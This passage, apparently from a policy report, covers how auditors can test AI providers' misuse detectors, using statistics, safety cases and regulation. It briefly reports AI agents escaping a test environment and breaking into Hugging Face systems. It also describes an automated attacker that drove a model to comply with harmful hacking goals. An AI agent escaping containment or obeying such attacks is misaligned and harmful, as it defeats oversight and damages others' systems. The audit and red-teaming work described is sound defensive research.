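Auditors often get much less than this. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

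Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Even the lowest typically takes a few weeks and costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, and auditors at that level largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second level, which takes months and costs about $1 million or more, auditors can remove and examine every safeguard and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. The two highest levels are meant to address deception, but they could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible in January 2026.

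The auditor's independence also matters. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits partly on whether the testers use the audited company's own family of models and whether the company can rewrite the logs. If an auditor uses a provider's model to label the test cases, the labels may contain the same mistakes as the detector's results, and the auditor will count those mistakes as correct. The auditor can detect later changes to the logs by collecting a digital fingerprint of each day's records as the provider writes them.

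### Planting test cases

The provider's senior managers must authorise the test cases, but the staff who review alerts should not know which accounts belong to the auditor. The accounts should vary in age, language and payment method, and some should use the API or a coding agent. The auditor also needs harmless cases that resemble crime, such as lessons on phishing, because otherwise a detector that flagged everybody would score perfectly. A sealed list of the test accounts lets a senior manager stop a case before anyone reports it to the police. Hacking cases should run on isolated systems, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

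Some test cases should imitate the ways criminals avoid detection, such as splitting one fraud across ten accounts or using a business customer's key (with that customer's consent). The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards individually and together. Individual tests show which safeguard has failed, while combined tests can reveal failures that appear only when safeguards interact.

Auditors can automate much of the work of writing test cases. To make training and test data for their probe, Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that can rewind a session, try another approach or alter the results that an AI agent receives from its tools. It got Reflection AI's Beam model to comply with 84 of 100 harmful hacking objectives within 256 queries each, while an older automated method succeeded with 54. The model may still refuse in a session with a harmful objective, so the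 auditor has to label each session by what happened rather than by what the attacker intended.

Suppose the auditor plants 300 independent criminal cases and the detectors miss none. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the detectors catch all 300 cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 1% of similar cases. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. One miss in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

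The upper bound depends on how many of the test cases are independent. If the auditor reworded each of ten scripts 30 times, and the detectors treat all versions of a script alike, the test contains only ten independent cases and the upper bound is 26%. The bound also applies only to crimes like those in the test. If criminals use a method the auditor has not thought of, the detectors could miss every instance of it.

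### Sampling traffic that nobody flagged

Real traffic may contain those unfamiliar methods, but they are hard to find. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million sessions, two checks in a row missed 190 of the 1,000 criminal sessions. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions would contain 0.19 of them on average, so the auditor would probably find none. The upper bound would then be 3 in 10,000 unflagged sessions, or about 3,000 missed criminal sessions, which is three times the actual number of criminal sessions.

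The auditor can better estimate how many criminal sessions the detector missed by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 100,000 sessions scored just below the threshold, and the auditor reads 10,000 of them at random and finds 12 criminal ones. Each session read represents ten in the group, so the auditor estimates that the group contains 120 criminal sessions. The auditor should still sample some of the remaining traffic, because the detector's worst misses score far below the threshold. Some sessions will remain ambiguous even after careful reading, and the auditor should report how many instead of counting them as harmless.

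The provider must also have kept the sessions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for 30 days by default. On the standard tier of Vertex AI, its cloud service for running models, Google keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. If it keeps only those prompts, an auditor who arrives later can check for false alerts but not for misses. To make misses checkable too, the provider would have to save a random sample of unflagged traffic in advance.

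### Estimating how many offenders nobody found

An auditor can also compare two ways of finding criminal accounts. Suppose automated detection finds 400. Tips from victims, police and other companies identify 100, including 20 that automated detection also found. Together the two methods have found 400 + 100 − 20 = 480 accounts.

Automated detection found 20 of the 100 accounts in the tips, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all criminal accounts, its 400 accounts imply a total of 2,000:

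*N* = (400 × 100) ÷ 20 = 2,000.

On this estimate, 1,520 criminal accounts remain unknown. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Because the overlap is only 20 accounts, chance could noticeably affect the estimate, and the 95% range for the total is roughly 1,400 to 3,000.

The calculation assumes that an account's chance of appearing in a tip does not depend on whether automated detection found it. In practice, both methods tend to find careless offenders and miss careful ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 3,000 criminals who disguise their requests from the detectors and whose victims never realise they have been cheated. Neither method finds any of them, so the counts are still 400, 100 and 20 and the estimate is still 2,000, although the true total is 5,000. The estimate can also be too high if tips come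 mainly from crimes that the detectors are poor at finding, because the two methods then find few of the same accounts.

The auditor can reduce the problem by making separate estimates for fraud, hacking and other crimes, provided each has enough cases. Tips that depend on the provider's detection should not count. If the provider bans an account and tells a bank, and the bank then reports that account to the provider, the case is on the second list only because it was on the first.

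### Checking the response to alerts

A correct alert is of little use if nobody acts on it. For each planted case a detector flags, the auditor should record when a reviewer first opened it, what the reviewer decided and when the decision took effect. The average delay can be misleading. If reviewers open 95 alerts within an hour and leave five for a month, the average is about a day and a half, which describes neither group.

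The auditor should also test whether reviewers clear the harmless cases, whether appeals work and whether a banned user can return. A separate team could try to open new accounts after each ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

The acceptable delay in detection depends on the crime. The fake dating profiles that Anthropic found sent nearly 170,000 messages a day. Someone planning a complicated attack may need months of help, which gives reviewers much longer to notice.

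### Repeating the audit after each change

An audit can go out of date quickly. A new model needs new probes, and even if the model stays the same, the provider may change a threshold, replace a classifier, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The audit report should therefore list the versions and settings it covers.

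After a change, the auditor can rerun the old test cases to see whether anything has become worse. The auditor also needs some new cases, because the provider may have trained its detectors on the old ones. If results improve only on the old cases, that suggests the detectors were fitted to those cases and did not get better at detecting misuse in general.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

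A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The AI Security Institute worked on it with Redwood Research, the MATS research programme and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

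The main claim is that the risk from the assistant stays below a stated level when safeguards are in place. To support it, the developer hires skilled people to try to get around the safeguards and records how long each takes to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer does not ban anyone during the main test, because bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time for every ban it would have imposed.

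The developer then calculates how much the delay reduces harm. If an offender needs *w* days of work with an unguarded model to reach a certain chance of success, and getting around the safeguards takes another *e* days, then

chance with safeguards after *w* + *e* days = chance without safeguards after *w* days.

Suppose 100 people attempt a crime each year, of whom 80 give up after 30 days and 20 after 90. With an unguarded model, their chance of success would be 1% after 10 days, 10% after 30 and 30% after 90, so we would expect 8 + 6 = 14 to succeed. If safeguards triple the time needed, the first group completes only 10 days' worth of work before giving up and the second 30, so the expected number of successes falls to 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. If two people would have succeeded without any AI, safeguards have reduced the model's contribution from 12 successful crimes to 0.8.

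In an example from Clymer and colleagues, testing continues after release, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after somebody found a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards, so responding within a month was fast enough. The figures are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

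An auditor can challenge specific claims in the argument, such as whether the hired testers were better than real offenders, or whether their requests resembled real ones. But the argument is less suitable for ordinary crime. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify where there are many routes to harm or where a few requests can quickly do serious damage. Fraud often has both features, and a scammer who gets past the safeguards could cheat many people within the month allowed for a repair.

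### What authorities can demand

The newest US state laws focus on dangerous capabilities and barely cover ordinary crime. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", including how they use outsiders to check their safeguards, but it does not require an independent audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

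A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. All the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures combined were below that dollar threshold. Theft, extortion and cyberattacks must also involve a model acting without meaningful human oversight, which seems to exclude crimes in which a person directs the model closely. Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting.

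New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments brought the act closer to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Because the two laws share some key definitions, New York's will probably exclude most ordinary fraud too.

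The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported. The Act also lets it demand documents and appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Act's code of practice fully covers intentional misuse, which they take to include fraud, while the two state laws cover it only partially. But the strictest duties apply to "systemic" risks, meaning harm that affects the EU as a whole, so the Commission might struggle to apply them to a provider that misses a lot of small scams.

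The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate such a provider for unfair or deceptive business practices, even without a catastrophe. In 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in October that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. If a provider advertised a detection rate it knew to be false, the FTC could treat this as deception, but no general US rule sets a minimum rate. Even the federal duty to report child sexual abuse material does not require companies to search for it.

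### Privacy, trade secrets and publication

Sampling unflagged traffic means strangers read the conversations of people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong. The provider can remove names before the auditor sees a session, allow reading only on its own premises, and delete the sample afterwards. Where customers hold their own records, the auditor needs their permission or must rely on planted cases. Planted cases expose no real customer, so an auditor should use them wherever they are sufficient and read real conversations mainly to look for crimes that nobody thought to test for.

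Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access. Casper and colleagues describe how auditors could run calculations on a model without being able to copy its weights, work in secure rooms at the company, and sign enforceable confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar restrictions. These measures cannot prevent every leak, but a few supervised auditors may be a smaller risk than the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

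Publishing the results could help offenders, but some details would help them much more than others. A scammer gains little from knowing that detectors missed 12% of planted romance scams, but could use the exact prompts that got through, the thresholds or the number of accounts that escaped notice. The auditor can publish the miss rate for each broad type of crime, the number of test cases, the margin of error and the access received, and give the remaining details only to the provider and regulators. If a specific weakness is still open, the auditor can delay publication for a fixed period while the provider fixes it.

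A provider could also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Under SB 53, companies may redact the documents it covers to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for audits of detection would let a regulator check later whether withholding a figure had protected the public or only the company.
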